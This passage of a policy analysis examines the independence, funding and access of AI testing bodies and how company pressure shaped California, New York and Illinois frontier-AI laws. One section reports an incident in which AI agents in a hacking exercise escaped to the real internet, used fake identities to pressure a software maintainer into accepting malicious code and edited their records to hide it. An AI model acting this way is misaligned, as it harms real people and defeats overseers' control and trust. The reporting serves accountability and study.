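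Testing bodies also have far less money than the companies they test. ABC News reports that CAISI receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of UK AISI's budget, which would be roughly $80 million. At the $65 billion a year that Kahn reported in August, Anthropic takes in CAISI's annual budget in about 80 minutes and UK AISI's in 11 hours. Revenue exaggerates the gap, because finding a model's faults costs far less than building it. But the testers have to hire from the same small group of people as the developers. Pay for most US civil servants is capped at around $200,000, and a frontier developer can offer several times that, or several times UK AISI's top research salaries, once shares are included.

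### Slow access in 2024

At the first global AI summit, in November 2023, Rishi Sunak announced that leading companies had agreed to let governments test their models before release. In April 2024, Politico reported that OpenAI and Meta had not given Britain's AI Safety Institute early access to their upcoming models, and that Anthropic had released its latest models in March without pre-release testing by the institute. Only Google DeepMind had allowed anything close to early access. Jack Clark of Anthropic told Politico that pre-deployment testing was "a nice idea but very difficult to implement."

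Clark had an interest in saying so, but his point was reasonable. The institute was less than six months old, and nobody had settled how long a test should take, how to keep an unreleased model secure or what a company should do with the results. Anthropic gave the institute Claude 3.5 Sonnet before releasing it that June, which suggests the difficulties were real and the company was willing to solve them. A regulator with legal powers would have faced the same practical problems, but it could have set a deadline instead of waiting, as the institute had to, until each company was ready.

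### Publishing bad news about Claude Mythos 5

On 28 July 2026, UK AISI's security staff noticed data leaving a testing system through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from. The institute had set AI agents a hacking exercise on a simulated network, but one of them had gone onto the real internet and tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. The agent created fake identities to press the project's maintainer to approve the code, but the maintainer refused. When someone challenged the agent in public, it edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless.

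UK AISI's *Incident Report* appeared one week later, on 4 August, and named the models. Agents had taken 19 unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of those actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 misbehaved in 9 of 43 runs, about one in five.

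The institute's follow-up in October was more damaging. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the exercise in simulation to find out why the model had attacked. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated too. It also frequently attacked in situations where it told the researchers, when they asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Telling the model that the target was a real, unrelated person did not make attacks less common, according to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026).

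Järviniemi and colleagues found similar problems in other companies' models, though Mythos 5 stood out. They recommended that evaluators count such behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when a model's reasoning shows it thinks it is in a simulation. If other testers follow that advice, developers will find it harder to dismiss a bad result by saying the model knew it was only a test.

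A tester that relies on a company's consent can therefore publish very bad news about that company. The August disclosure is weaker evidence of this than the October report, because the institute could hardly have kept the matter quiet. Its own experiment had targeted strangers, and it had to warn both GitHub, which hosted the software project, and the people the agents had contacted. In the October report, the institute could have described only what went wrong with its security.

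Both UK AISI and Anthropic also had something to defend. UK AISI admitted that it had left internet access open, had no monitoring designed to watch the tests live, and had been too slow to revisit those choices as models improved. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions had led the agent to believe that it could solve the exercise only by going beyond the rules. Anthropic's first response, quoted in Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026), was that the incident showed the need for "a broader conversation" about how to evaluate AI agents safely. This response directed attention to the test as much as to the model. By October Anthropic was calling the model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty" in an assessment it published on the same day as the institute's.

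Anthropic presents itself as the safety-minded developer, so it had more to gain from candour than most of its rivals would. A company that markets itself on speed or price might be less receptive to the same tester.

XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the two organisations still disagreed on whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they recognised that they were being evaluated. UK AISI can count attacks and read a model's reasoning, but Anthropic knows how it trained the model. Nothing suggests that Anthropic withheld evidence here, but a company could mislead a tester on this kind of question because it holds most of the relevant records.

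### Whether Anthropic cut off its critic

About a month after the August report, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without submitting it to UK AISI. This was the first time the company had bypassed the institute, according to a Financial Times report relayed in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026). The institute did test OpenAI's new Astra model that week. Retaliation is an obvious suspicion if access ends soon after an unwelcome finding, and only at the company that came off worst.

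The US government's actions are a better explanation. After the export-control order in June, Anthropic said Mythos 5.1 was available only to a set of American organisations while it worked with the government to widen access. Later in September, the White House asked both Anthropic and OpenAI to keep their newest models from the British testers until American officials had reviewed them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, according to Politico, as cited in Kelly's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (2026). A senior official told Politico that this had been the policy "with every new frontier model that comes out."

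That claim is hard to reconcile with UK AISI's test of Astra, unless American officials had already finished reviewing Astra. Anthropic might also have welcomed a government request that spared it another test by the institute. Still, the October publications show the two organisations working on the same incident in parallel, and UK AISI's replays included newer Claude models. The institute could have bought access to some of those models as an ordinary customer, so their inclusion doesn't show that it had kept its privileged access.

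*Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) describes British fears that only the US government would end up reviewing frontier models. UK AISI therefore depends on both the developer and the developer's home government, neither of which it controls, and in September the home government probably mattered more.

### Who stopped CAISI from publishing

CAISI stopped publishing its evaluations in June 2026, after the Trump administration told it to pause while officials carried out that month's executive order on frontier models. The Wall Street Journal first reported the pause and, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, named Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, as one of the officials who gave the instruction. The instruction came amid concern that people could misuse advanced models, including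 Anthropic's Mythos, for cyberattacks or biological weapons.

No evidence has emerged that a company asked for the halt. OpenAI had publicly called for a stronger CAISI the week before, but this is not conclusive, since a company could sincerely want a well-funded tester and still prefer that its reports stay private.

American companies had mixed interests in CAISI's silence, which hides embarrassing results about their models but also ended a series of reports that helped them. CAISI had published critical evaluations of models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, in September 2025 and May 2026. Senator Ted Budd, a Republican from North Carolina, praised that work in a letter (Senator Budd's office, 2026) and asked Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, to let CAISI publish "to the extent possible." Budd also noted that the June order lets the director of the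 National Security Agency decide when to share classified assessments with developers and researchers.

A struggle between government offices explains the halt at least as well as industry pressure does. Some officials told the Journal that the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing, and the Journal described the order as a win for Cairncross and the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. But CAISI's influence inside government did not obviously shrink. Johnson reported in *Director of Commerce AI standards office out after three months* that the White House had made the centre's work one of its main ways of deciding which models were a step change in capability.

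The secrecy extends beyond CAISI to the wider testing framework. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the framework was still unpublished in September. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that in November Cairncross's office declined to give key documents to the Protect Democracy Project, a nonprofit that had sued for them and reached an agreement with the government in September.

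The halt does not meet Carpenter and Moss's test for capture, because there is no sign that companies intended it or brought it about. For people outside government, though, the result may be much the same as if they had. If CAISI found a serious fault in an American model, the public would probably learn of it only if the developer or a leaker disclosed it. Some critics told the Associated Press that officials might now alter or mute findings in deference to the industry. Others thought that working closer to the president might bring CAISI more money.

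### What companies submit in public

Officials also learn about AI from written comments on proposed rules. If companies were flooding agencies with technical material that nobody could check, some of it should appear in those comments.

Tran and colleagues studied comments submitted to 40 federal dockets at 10 agencies. Dockets are the public files on individual proposals and requests, and the researchers chose only those that had led to some government response, such as a report or guidance. They started with 13,698 comments and removed those under two pages, mass-produced letters and files they could not read, which left 2,664. They then used an AI model to extract the sources each comment cited.

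A business comment of typical length cited about four sources. Comments of the same length from other organisations cited more, ranging from 1.7 times as many for trade associations to 2.4 times as many for universities. Only individuals cited fewer sources than businesses. Businesses cited about six web pages for every research article, and universities cited research articles about eight times as often as businesses did.

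Tran and colleagues did not find that businesses cited themselves more than others did, although earlier research on food companies had led them to expect it. Of the 779 commenters in this part of the study, just over half cited their own organisation's work at least once, but 38 commenters made 2,093 of the 3,817 self-citations, or 55%. Those 38 were 13 civil society groups, 10 businesses, nine universities and six trade associations. Tran and colleagues conclude that any danger of information capture through comments comes more from a few organisations that keep submitting their own evidence than from industry in general.

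When businesses cited their own research, 64% of it had not yet been peer reviewed, compared with 39% for universities. But that comparison covers only 117 business self-citations, and 42% of all the research commenters cited was unreviewed, which is normal in such a fast-moving field.

A study of citations in public comments cannot reveal private influence. Suppose a developer sends an agency a three-page comment with four citations, then spends ten hours showing officials confidential test results. The study would record only the citations. A company with good private access may cite less because it has no need to persuade anyone through public comments. UK AISI and CAISI get their most important information under confidential arrangements that produce no public comment.

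The business category also covers any company that commented, so it doesn't separate frontier developers from other companies. Tran and colleagues did not measure whether citations changed officials' minds, since many of the proposals have not led to a regulation.

### Who produces the evidence

Counting citations by commenter can also hide evidence that came from the industry, because when a university cites a paper that a developer wrote or paid for, the citation counts toward the university's total.

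*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) argues that this happens on a large scale. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta were among the 20 organisations with the most papers at NeurIPS 2023, one of the largest AI research conferences. The paper also cites earlier research that found a large majority of academic computer scientists had at some point worked for big technology companies or taken money from them.

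Companies also decide which failures to explain. In February 2023 Microsoft launched Bing Chat, a search assistant that sometimes became aggressive and threatened its users. Microsoft fixed the product but never published a report on what caused the behaviour, so other researchers could not learn from the failure.

Casper and colleagues mainly criticize the demand that governments wait for stronger evidence before they regulate AI. Governor Newsom gave a lack of empirical evidence as one reason for vetoing California's SB 1047. Casper and colleagues think waiting can become circular, because companies hold much of the evidence and will not have to release it until someone regulates them. They argue that governments should start with rules that produce evidence, and they set out 15 policy goals for doing so.

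They also found that a well-known article calling for evidence-based AI policy did not disclose that five of its 17 authors had links to AI businesses. One was Meta's vice-president of AI research, and others had co-founded AI companies. A note was later added to the article saying that several authors had unlisted affiliations, without naming them.

Readers should have known about those links, but the links don't make the article's argument wrong. Casper and colleagues compare AI developers to tobacco companies, which cast doubt on the harm their products did, but the comparison fits some developers better than others. Anthropic published severe criticism of its own model in October, and much of the best evidence about dangerous AI behaviour comes from developers' own researchers. Outsiders cannot judge how much developers leave out, because a study that a company never released will not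 appear in a citation count or a literature review.

### Compulsory access, funding and a right to publish

A law requiring developers to submit models for testing would stop them from withdrawing access from a tester that criticizes them. The EU's AI Office can already demand access. Britain could make testing a condition of selling a model there, but a developer might then release its models late in Britain or not at all. The US government could also forbid an American company to comply, in which case Britain could not test the model and the company could not sell it there.

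Compulsion is also more effective at obtaining a company's models than its knowledge. A reluctant company could hand over exactly what the law listed without helping testers understand it, as Reiss would expect of companies that fear punishment. The July incident shows that a tester holding models without safeguards can endanger the public, so any power to demand such models should come with security rules for the tester. Using that power only when cooperation fails might avoid some of these problems. Most testing would remain cooperative, but a company could no longer end it because it disliked a report.

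Both bodies already get their budgets from government, but CAISI's is too small. New York's levy on large developers offers one model for funding it. Charging Anthropic alone 0.1% of its revenue would raise about $65 million a year, more than six times CAISI's budget. The rate should be fixed in law, because regular negotiations over fees give companies leverage. The US Food and Drug Administration has collected fees from drug companies since 1992, and Congress renews them every five years after the agency has negotiated terms with the industry. Critics have long complained that this gives the companies too much say over how the agency works. Private auditors, which Illinois will require from 2028, would be in an even weaker position if the developers chose and paid them.

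A legal duty to publish might have kept CAISI's reports public. More money would not have, because the instruction to withhold them came from the White House. The law could require the tester to release a summary within 60 days and let the developer correct errors in it but not block its release. Someone independent of both the developer and the White House would decide which details could help an attacker. UK AISI's reports on Mythos 5 suggest that this is workable, since they explain how the model misbehaved without making the attack much easier to copy.

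Giving testing bodies a right to publish their results could mislead the public if testing stayed voluntary. Suppose developers release ten models a year and submit all of them while results stay private, but the makers of the two most dangerous models decline testing once publication is certain. The public then reads eight reassuring reports and may conclude that frontier models are safer than they are. Compulsory access would ensure that the other two models were also tested.

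UK AISI could reduce that danger now, without a new law, by publishing which models it has requested, when it received each one, and who withheld any it did not receive. An entry for Mythos 5.1 would show whether Anthropic or the White House withheld that model.

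## How company pressure changed the state frontier-AI laws

Only a legislature can give a testing body the power to compel a company, and US states have gone much further than Congress in regulating frontier developers. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws since 2025, after California's governor vetoed a more demanding bill in 2024. The drafts and some of the letters companies sent about them are public. For a few changes, these documents show what a company asked for and whether legislators agreed.

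### What Anthropic asked for in SB 1047

Senator Scott Wiener introduced California's SB 1047 in February 2024. By March the bill proposed a new state body to oversee developers, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024). The final text, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), covered models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations and more than $100 million to train. It also covered models made by spending more than $10 million to train one of those models further.

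Before training a covered model, a developer would have to protect it from theft, be able to shut it down, and publish a safety plan. Before release, the developer would have to assess whether the model could cause or help cause a "critical harm," such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on infrastructure. If the risk was unreasonable, the developer could not release the model. An outside auditor would check compliance every year from 2026, and developers would have 72 hours to report a safety incident.

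If a violation caused injury, property damage or an imminent threat to public safety, the Attorney General could seek a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and up to 30% for a later violation. For a model trained with $100 million of computing power, the maximum penalties would be $10 million and $30 million.

Wiener's earlier version had been tougher. On 23 July 2024 Anthropic (2024) told the chair of an Assembly committee that it would support the bill only with substantial amendments. It wanted the state to require companies to publish safety plans but let each company decide what to put in its plan. The state would punish companies that lied about their plans, and a company whose poor plan contributed to a catastrophe would share the liability. Anthropic argued that nobody yet knew which precautions worked best, so officials could easily require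 the wrong ones. Its leaders had spent months writing a safety policy, and the first product launch under it still exposed many ambiguities.

The final bill gave Anthropic some of what it wanted:

| Anthropic's request | Final bill |
|---|---|
| Abolish the planned Frontier Model Division | Done, but another agency took over some of its powers |
| Limit enforcement before any harm | Mostly done, though courts could still order a company to act |
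| Let the quality of a safety plan count when a court judges whether a company took reasonable care | Done |
| Drop rules on uniform pricing of computing power and models | Done |
| Drop identity checks on cloud companies' largest customers | Refused |
| Allow 15 days to report incidents instead of 72 hours | Refused |
| Leave contractors out of the whistleblower rules | Refused |
| Remove a catch-all category of "other grave harms" | Refused |

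In August Anthropic (2024) told Governor Newsom that the bill was now about halfway between the original version and Anthropic's proposal, and that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs." Wiener, the bill's author, said he had accepted "a number of very reasonable amendments" and addressed the core concerns of Anthropic and many others in the industry (Zeff, 2024, *California weakens bill to prevent AI disasters before final vote*). Few claims about company influence on AI law are this well supported, because the company and the bill's author agree about what happened.

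They do not show whether the changes were good for the public. Shared liability could cost Anthropic a great deal, which makes its proposal more credible than a simple request for relief. But a company can only pay what it has. If a model contributed to a disaster that cost $100 billion and its developer was worth $20 billion, the developer could pay at most a fifth of the damage. Liability would therefore give it too little reason to be careful, which is one of the best arguments for enforcement before harm occurs, which Anthropic wanted to limit.

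Yew and Judge cite the warning against early, prescriptive rules in Anthropic's August letter as an example of a company using the immaturity of the science to resist legislation. But the warning appears in the letter's list of the bill's benefits. Anthropic then said the bill would give companies a reason to develop the science.

### The other companies and the veto

*Comparative Global AI Regulation* (2024) lists Google and Meta among the opponents of SB 1047. OpenAI also opposed the bill, arguing that the federal government should deal with the risks of frontier models. Andreessen Horowitz (2024) told Wiener that the bill would hinder innovation and investment and weaken America's lead.

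House Science Committee Democrats (2024) wrote to the speaker of the Assembly that the August amendments had improved the bill but left "substantial problems" in its design. Nancy Pelosi, Ro Khanna and London Breed, then mayor of San Francisco, also opposed it. All three represented the region where the AI industry is based, so they may have been listening to the same companies or worrying about local jobs. Academics were divided, but Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, three of the best-known AI researchers, supported the bill. It passed the Assembly by 48 votes to 16 and the Senate by 30 to 9.

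Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. In *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024), he objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. He also thought it applied strict standards to even the most basic uses of a large model, whether or not the setting was risky, and that it was not based on evidence about what AI systems can do. He agreed with Wiener that California should not wait for a catastrophe before acting.

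Newsom's first objection is hard to reconcile with SB 53, which he signed a year later. That law also covers only models above 10²⁶ operations, and most of its duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. If Newsom had mainly been worried about small, dangerous models, he would have wanted a broader law. SB 53 is more consistent with the other two objections, since its requirements are lighter and its incident reports should produce some of the missing evidence. Newsom began his message by noting that California is home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, but he did not mention a request from any of them.

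### SB 53 and the experts' report

Newsom turned to a group of academics for advice, including Fei-Fei Li, whom West Hawaii Today's *Gavin Newsom vetoes California's contentious AI safety bill* (2024) described as a scholar and entrepreneur. Li led the group with Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. Their *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (June 2025) recommended that developers disclose more about their safety practices and report incidents, that outsiders verify these disclosures, and that the law protect employees who raise concerns.

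Li had a stake in the subject because Andreessen Horowitz had invested in her start-up, World Labs. She had also publicly opposed SB 1047 before the veto. The report still went further than some companies wanted, particularly on outside verification.

Wiener's SB 53 began as a bill on whistleblowers and a public computing cluster, and he added disclosure duties after the report. Large developers must now publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. They generally have 15 days to report an incident. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025), in a comparison of state laws, gives the deadline as 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, and the maximum penalty as $1 million.

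SB 53 leaves out much of SB 1047. It has no ban on releasing a dangerous model, no required shutdown capability, no identity checks on cloud customers, and no penalties that rise with the cost of training. A draft from July 2025 would have required yearly audits from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement before the final vote. The experts' report cannot be the reason for that cut, because it had recommended outside verification.

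The 15-day deadline is the one Anthropic requested for SB 1047. The match suggests influence but does not prove it, because 15 days is a fairly obvious choice and the 24-hour rule for emergencies is stricter than anything in the earlier bill.

Encode, an advocacy group, was among SB 53's sponsors, and Anthropic endorsed the bill. OpenAI's Lehane (2025), in *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*, instead asked Newsom to let companies satisfy state law by following federal or international frameworks. OpenAI got a small part of what it asked for. SB 53 lets the state accept an equivalent federal rule on incident reporting, but it makes no such allowance for foreign rules or for a company's other duties.

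### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislators made their first large concessions before they voted. An early 2025 draft from the New York State Senate required a yearly outside audit and protected whistleblowers. The version that passed in June, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), dropped both provisions. It also made it harder to hold developers responsible when someone else used their model to do harm. The draft required only that the developer's activities had made the harm substantially easier or more likely, while the June text required those activities to be a substantial factor in a harm that the developer could have foreseen and reasonably prevented.

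The June version still placed heavy demands on companies that had trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and had spent over $100 million on computing power for such models. They could not release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and they had to report safety incidents within 72 hours. The Attorney General could seek a court order or a penalty of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Jack Clark of Anthropic said that month that the company had no official position on the bill, but he worried it was broad enough to endanger smaller companies.

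Governor Hochul signed the bill on 19 December 2025 on condition that the legislature bring it closer to California's law, according to the encyclopedia article *Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. National Law Review's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026) lists the main terms of the deal as a $500 million revenue threshold in place of the spending threshold, lower penalties, and a new oversight office. The amendment that Hochul signed in March 2026 kept those terms and replaced much of the original text with California's wording, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026).

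The law due to take effect on 1 January 2027 therefore does not ban risky releases, though it does bar large developers from operating in New York without filing a disclosure statement. The penalties are a tenth of what they were, at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and the Act no longer expressly allows the Attorney General to seek a court order.

The deadline for reporting incidents is still 72 hours, but it now applies to far fewer incidents. The June text required developers to report the theft of a frontier model if it clearly increased the risk of critical harm. Under the final text from the New York State Legislature, a theft counts only if it results in death or injury. The June text also covered models acting on their own in ways no user had requested. The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, which SB 53 did not cover, would therefore probably have counted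 under the June text but probably not under the final one.

The final law is stricter than the June version in a few ways. Large developers must send the state summaries of the risks from models they use internally, normally every three months. The threshold for a catastrophe is more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, down from 100. The new office can also write further rules, which nobody could do under the June version.

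The switch to a revenue threshold helps newcomers more than established developers. A start-up that raises billions of dollars and trains a frontier model before it has anything to sell would have faced the full requirements of the June version. Under the final version, it has only lighter duties, such as reporting incidents and publishing basic information about its models. If OpenAI and Anthropic wanted the law to hold back well-funded challengers, this change made it less likely to do so.

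### Illinois adds audits

The Illinois bill, SB 315, began in January 2025 with a different text. Senators replaced all of it in May 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Organisational requirement in Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB0315)*, and the legislature passed the new version on 29 May. The Daily Herald reports that five senators and no House members voted against it.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* mostly follows the California and New York laws, and uses New York's thresholds, penalties and 72-hour deadline. Its main addition is a requirement that, from 2028, each large developer hire an independent auditor every year to check whether it is following its own framework. The law firm Akerman points out that California and New York have no clear way to verify this.

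To protect the auditor's independence, the Act bars the auditor and the developer from having a financial interest in each other, and the developer may not make payment depend on the result. The auditor must have access to people with technical expertise in frontier safety and can see unredacted documents. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the auditor's report within 30 days of receiving it.

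Other terms favour the developer. It chooses and pays the auditor, who will usually want the job again next year. It can require the auditor to read documents on its premises and can forbid note-taking. The Attorney General has a right only to a redacted report, whereas SB 1047 would have given the office the full one. The audit also measures a company against its own promises. If a company's framework commits it to testing once a year whether its models could help someone build biological weapons, it complies by running one test, even if every outside expert thinks it should run twelve.

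OpenAI and Anthropic supported SB 315, but the trade group TechNet did not want the audits. Its representative Ninia Linero told a committee that private auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards, the Springfield Business Journal reported. The criticism is fair because standards for such audits barely exist, although the delay until 2028 gives auditors and officials some time to develop them.

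OpenAI wrote in an opinion piece for the Daily Herald that it had engaged with Illinois policymakers as SB 315 took shape. Representative Daniel Didech, its House sponsor, had already included the audits in an earlier bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act*, so OpenAI's engagement does not mean it proposed them.

OpenAI had also backed a rival proposal, SB 3444, which Senator Bill Cunningham introduced in February 2026. The bill would have protected developers from liability for critical harms, including the death or serious injury of 100 or more people and property damage of at least $1 billion, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI backs Illinois bill shielding AI firms from mass casualty liability*. A developer would be protected if it had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly and had published the required safety and transparency reports,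 according to Particle News' *OpenAI backs Illinois bill limiting AI lab liability for catastrophic harm*.

Anthropic also wanted the law to give weight to a developer's published safety documents after a disaster, but its 2024 proposal would have had the opposite effect. A careless plan would have helped victims win their case, whereas under SB 3444, publishing the documents would help even a negligent developer avoid the case altogether. SB 315 contains no such protection and leaves a developer's duties under other laws intact.

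### The bills compared

The RAISE Act has two rows because the version that passed in June 2025 differs so much from the final law.

| Bill | Main duties | Threshold | Maximum penalty | Enforcement | Company positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, vetoed 2024 | Safety plan, shutdown capability, yearly audit, 72-hour reports, no release at unreasonable risk | 10²⁶ operations and $100 million training cost | 10% of training computing cost, then 30% | Attorney General, with court orders possible before harm | Anthropic hesitantly for; OpenAI, Google and Meta against |
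| SB 53, signed 2025 | Publish and follow a framework, 15-day reports | 10²⁶ operations; most duties also need $500 million revenue | $1 million | Attorney General | Anthropic for; OpenAI wanted other frameworks to count |
| RAISE Act, June 2025 | Safety plan, 72-hour reports, no release at unreasonable risk | 10²⁶ operations and $100 million training cost | $10 million, then $30 million | Attorney General, with court orders | Anthropic undecided, with concerns about breadth |
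| RAISE Act, final | Publish and follow a framework, 72-hour reports on fewer incidents | 10²⁶ operations; most duties also need $500 million revenue | $1 million, then $3 million | Attorney General and a new state office | OpenAI and Anthropic for |
| SB 315, signed 2026 | As in the final RAISE Act, plus yearly audits from 2028 | As in the final RAISE Act | $1 million, then $3 million | Attorney General; a state agency collects reports | OpenAI and Anthropic for; TechNet against the audits |

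### Two changes against the standard for capture

Under Carpenter and Moss's three-part standard, two of the changes in these bills give very different results.

**From a release ban to disclosure.** SB 1047 would have banned unreasonably risky releases, while SB 53 mainly requires developers to explain how they manage risk and to do what they say. Companies benefited from this change, but Newsom's experts also wanted a law based on disclosure, with outsiders checking it. No company wrote the experts' report, so it can serve as an account of the public interest. By that standard, the disclosure duties were a gain and the lack of audits was a loss. Hinton, Bengio and Russell, who supported SB 1047 with the ban in it, might well consider the whole change a loss.

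The public record shows that in July 2024 Anthropic asked for a law built around published plans, that Newsom vetoed the stronger bill, and that Wiener added disclosure duties after the experts recommended them. It is reasonable to infer that the companies' opposition caused the veto, since a governor is unlikely to ignore three of the state's most important employers, but senior members of Newsom's own party also objected to the bill. There is no sign that companies supplied the experts' conclusions. The shift from the stronger bill to disclosure duties does not meet the standard, and honest disagreement about how to regulate a new technology explains much of it. The removal of audits from SB 53 is more suspicious, because it went against the experts' advice.

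The case for capture is stronger for New York's lower fines. In June 2025, the legislature set the maximum fine for a first violation at $10 million. One can measure the public interest by what the elected legislators chose, or by whether the fine is large enough to make compliance worthwhile. Suppose a developer could save $4 million a year by abandoning a safeguard it had promised, with a 50% chance of being caught. With a maximum fine of $10 million, it would expect to lose up to $5 million, which is more than it would save. With a maximum of $1 million, it would expect to lose at most $500,000. Concern for its reputation might still lead the company to keep its promise, but the fine would give it little reason to.

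Defenders of the New York amendments usually argue that companies should not have to follow different rules in every state. That is a good reason to copy California's definitions and reporting forms, but a poor reason to cut fines, because a higher fine does not make a rule harder to follow. The negotiators evidently did not think the fines had to match, since New York's maximum fine for repeat violations is three times California's. Protecting small companies cannot explain the cut, because these penalties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue.

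So the change moved the law towards the industry's interest, and it is hard to find a public benefit. The evidence that company pressure caused the change is weaker. Hochul is on record demanding changes. Curi (2026), in *OpenAI expands policy team amid legislative headwinds*, reported that OpenAI had "successfully influenced" the laws in California and New York, but did not say which provisions. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) blames "heavy industry influence" for the loss of New York's audit requirement. It says that the state had initially passed the requirement, but the drafts show that it was removed before the June vote, so Hochul's negotiations cannot have been the cause.

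Industry pressure seems the more likely explanation for the lower fines, but this is an inference. There is no evidence that a company asked for lower fines, and neither Hochul nor the bill's sponsors have made an admission like Wiener's in 2024. Hochul could also have wanted a law that would attract less hostility from the federal government, since President Trump had signed an order against state AI laws eight days earlier. If industry pressure is the correct explanation, this is weak capture, because a disclosure law with small fines is still better than no law.

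### Whether the laws grew stronger

Among laws in force or due to take effect, each new state frontier AI law has been stricter than the last. No state had one at the end of 2024. California then required disclosure, New York added a dedicated office and a faster general deadline for reports, and Illinois added audits. Companies and investors spent heavily on lobbying and elections throughout this period, so the trend is evidence against the claim that the industry controls state legislatures.

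Critics can reply that these laws went only as far as the companies could accept. OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, calls its strategy "reverse federalism," which means persuading enough large states to adopt similar laws that they become a national standard. Politico's *Inside the next phase of OpenAI’s political strategy* described the aim as safety laws "that the industry can live with." After Illinois acted, Lehane (2026), in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, welcomed the three states' laws as a move towards a common baseline. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, in *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), thinks they already amount to a national standard in practice, since frontier developers operate in all three states.

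The two readings differ because one compares the law in 2026 with having no law, which makes it a clear advance, and the other compares it with what legislators in California and New York had voted for, which makes it a retreat. SB 1047 would have required audits two years earlier than Illinois, given the Attorney General the full results, and set much larger penalties for expensive models. Both SB 1047 and the June RAISE Act would also have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe.

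The California and New York laws fall short of what Anthropic said it wanted. In its August 2024 letter, Anthropic called transparent safety practices essential but warned that with transparency alone, companies could "declare very weak safety and security practices" and face little more than public disapproval. It also wanted stronger incentives, such as greater liability for catastrophes. Neither law includes them, apart from fines that are trivial for companies of this size. The laws therefore do not simply reflect Anthropic's wishes, though they may be closer to those of other companies.

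A company's support for a law is also poor evidence that it shaped the law. It may support a bill because the bill is harmless, because it expects to lose, or because it already does what the bill requires and wants its rivals to do the same. The last reason is plausible here, since the New York legislature found that the major developers had already made published safety frameworks an industry practice. For those developers, much of the new law only makes an existing promise binding.

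Audits are the best test of whether the companies could keep unwanted requirements out of state law, because three earlier attempts to require them had failed. Didech's Illinois bill already included an audit requirement, which passed despite TechNet's opposition. OpenAI had fought SB 1047 in 2024 and wanted a liability shield in early 2026, but by May it was supporting audits without the shield. Nathan Calvin of Encode, usually a critic of OpenAI, told Politico he was pleasantly surprised. OpenAI seems to have been adjusting to what it could not prevent more than dictating terms, although it may also have decided that audits of its own promises would be little burden.

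Public opinion probably made audits harder to resist. A Quinnipiac poll found that 86% of Americans favour mandatory independent safety standards for AI developers even if AI develops more slowly, according to *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026). Even so, California made outside verification voluntary when it returned to the subject in September 2026. SB 813 lets the state approve organisations that evaluate AI systems, but developers don't have to use them. The same month, OpenAI said in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026) that it wanted mandatory national safety requirements based on what models can do.

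The companies have been most successful in opposing the power to stop a model's release. Under all three state laws, a developer that publishes its framework, follows it and reports honestly may still release a model that independent experts consider too dangerous.

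## Federal action on state AI laws and on the companies

Congress could override the AI laws that California, New York and Illinois have enacted. Much of the industry has asked it to since 2025, but so far it has not. In June 2026, however, the federal government forced a company to withdraw two models it had already released, a step that none of the three state laws allows.

### The case for one national rule

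A developer releases the same model in all fifty states, so the strictest state can set the rules for people who never voted there. Differences between state laws also cost money without making anyone safer. From January 2027, a developer will generally have 15 days to report a serious incident to California but 72 hours to report it to New York. National security is another reason for a federal rule, because judging whether a model would help a foreign military may require intelligence that state officials cannot see.

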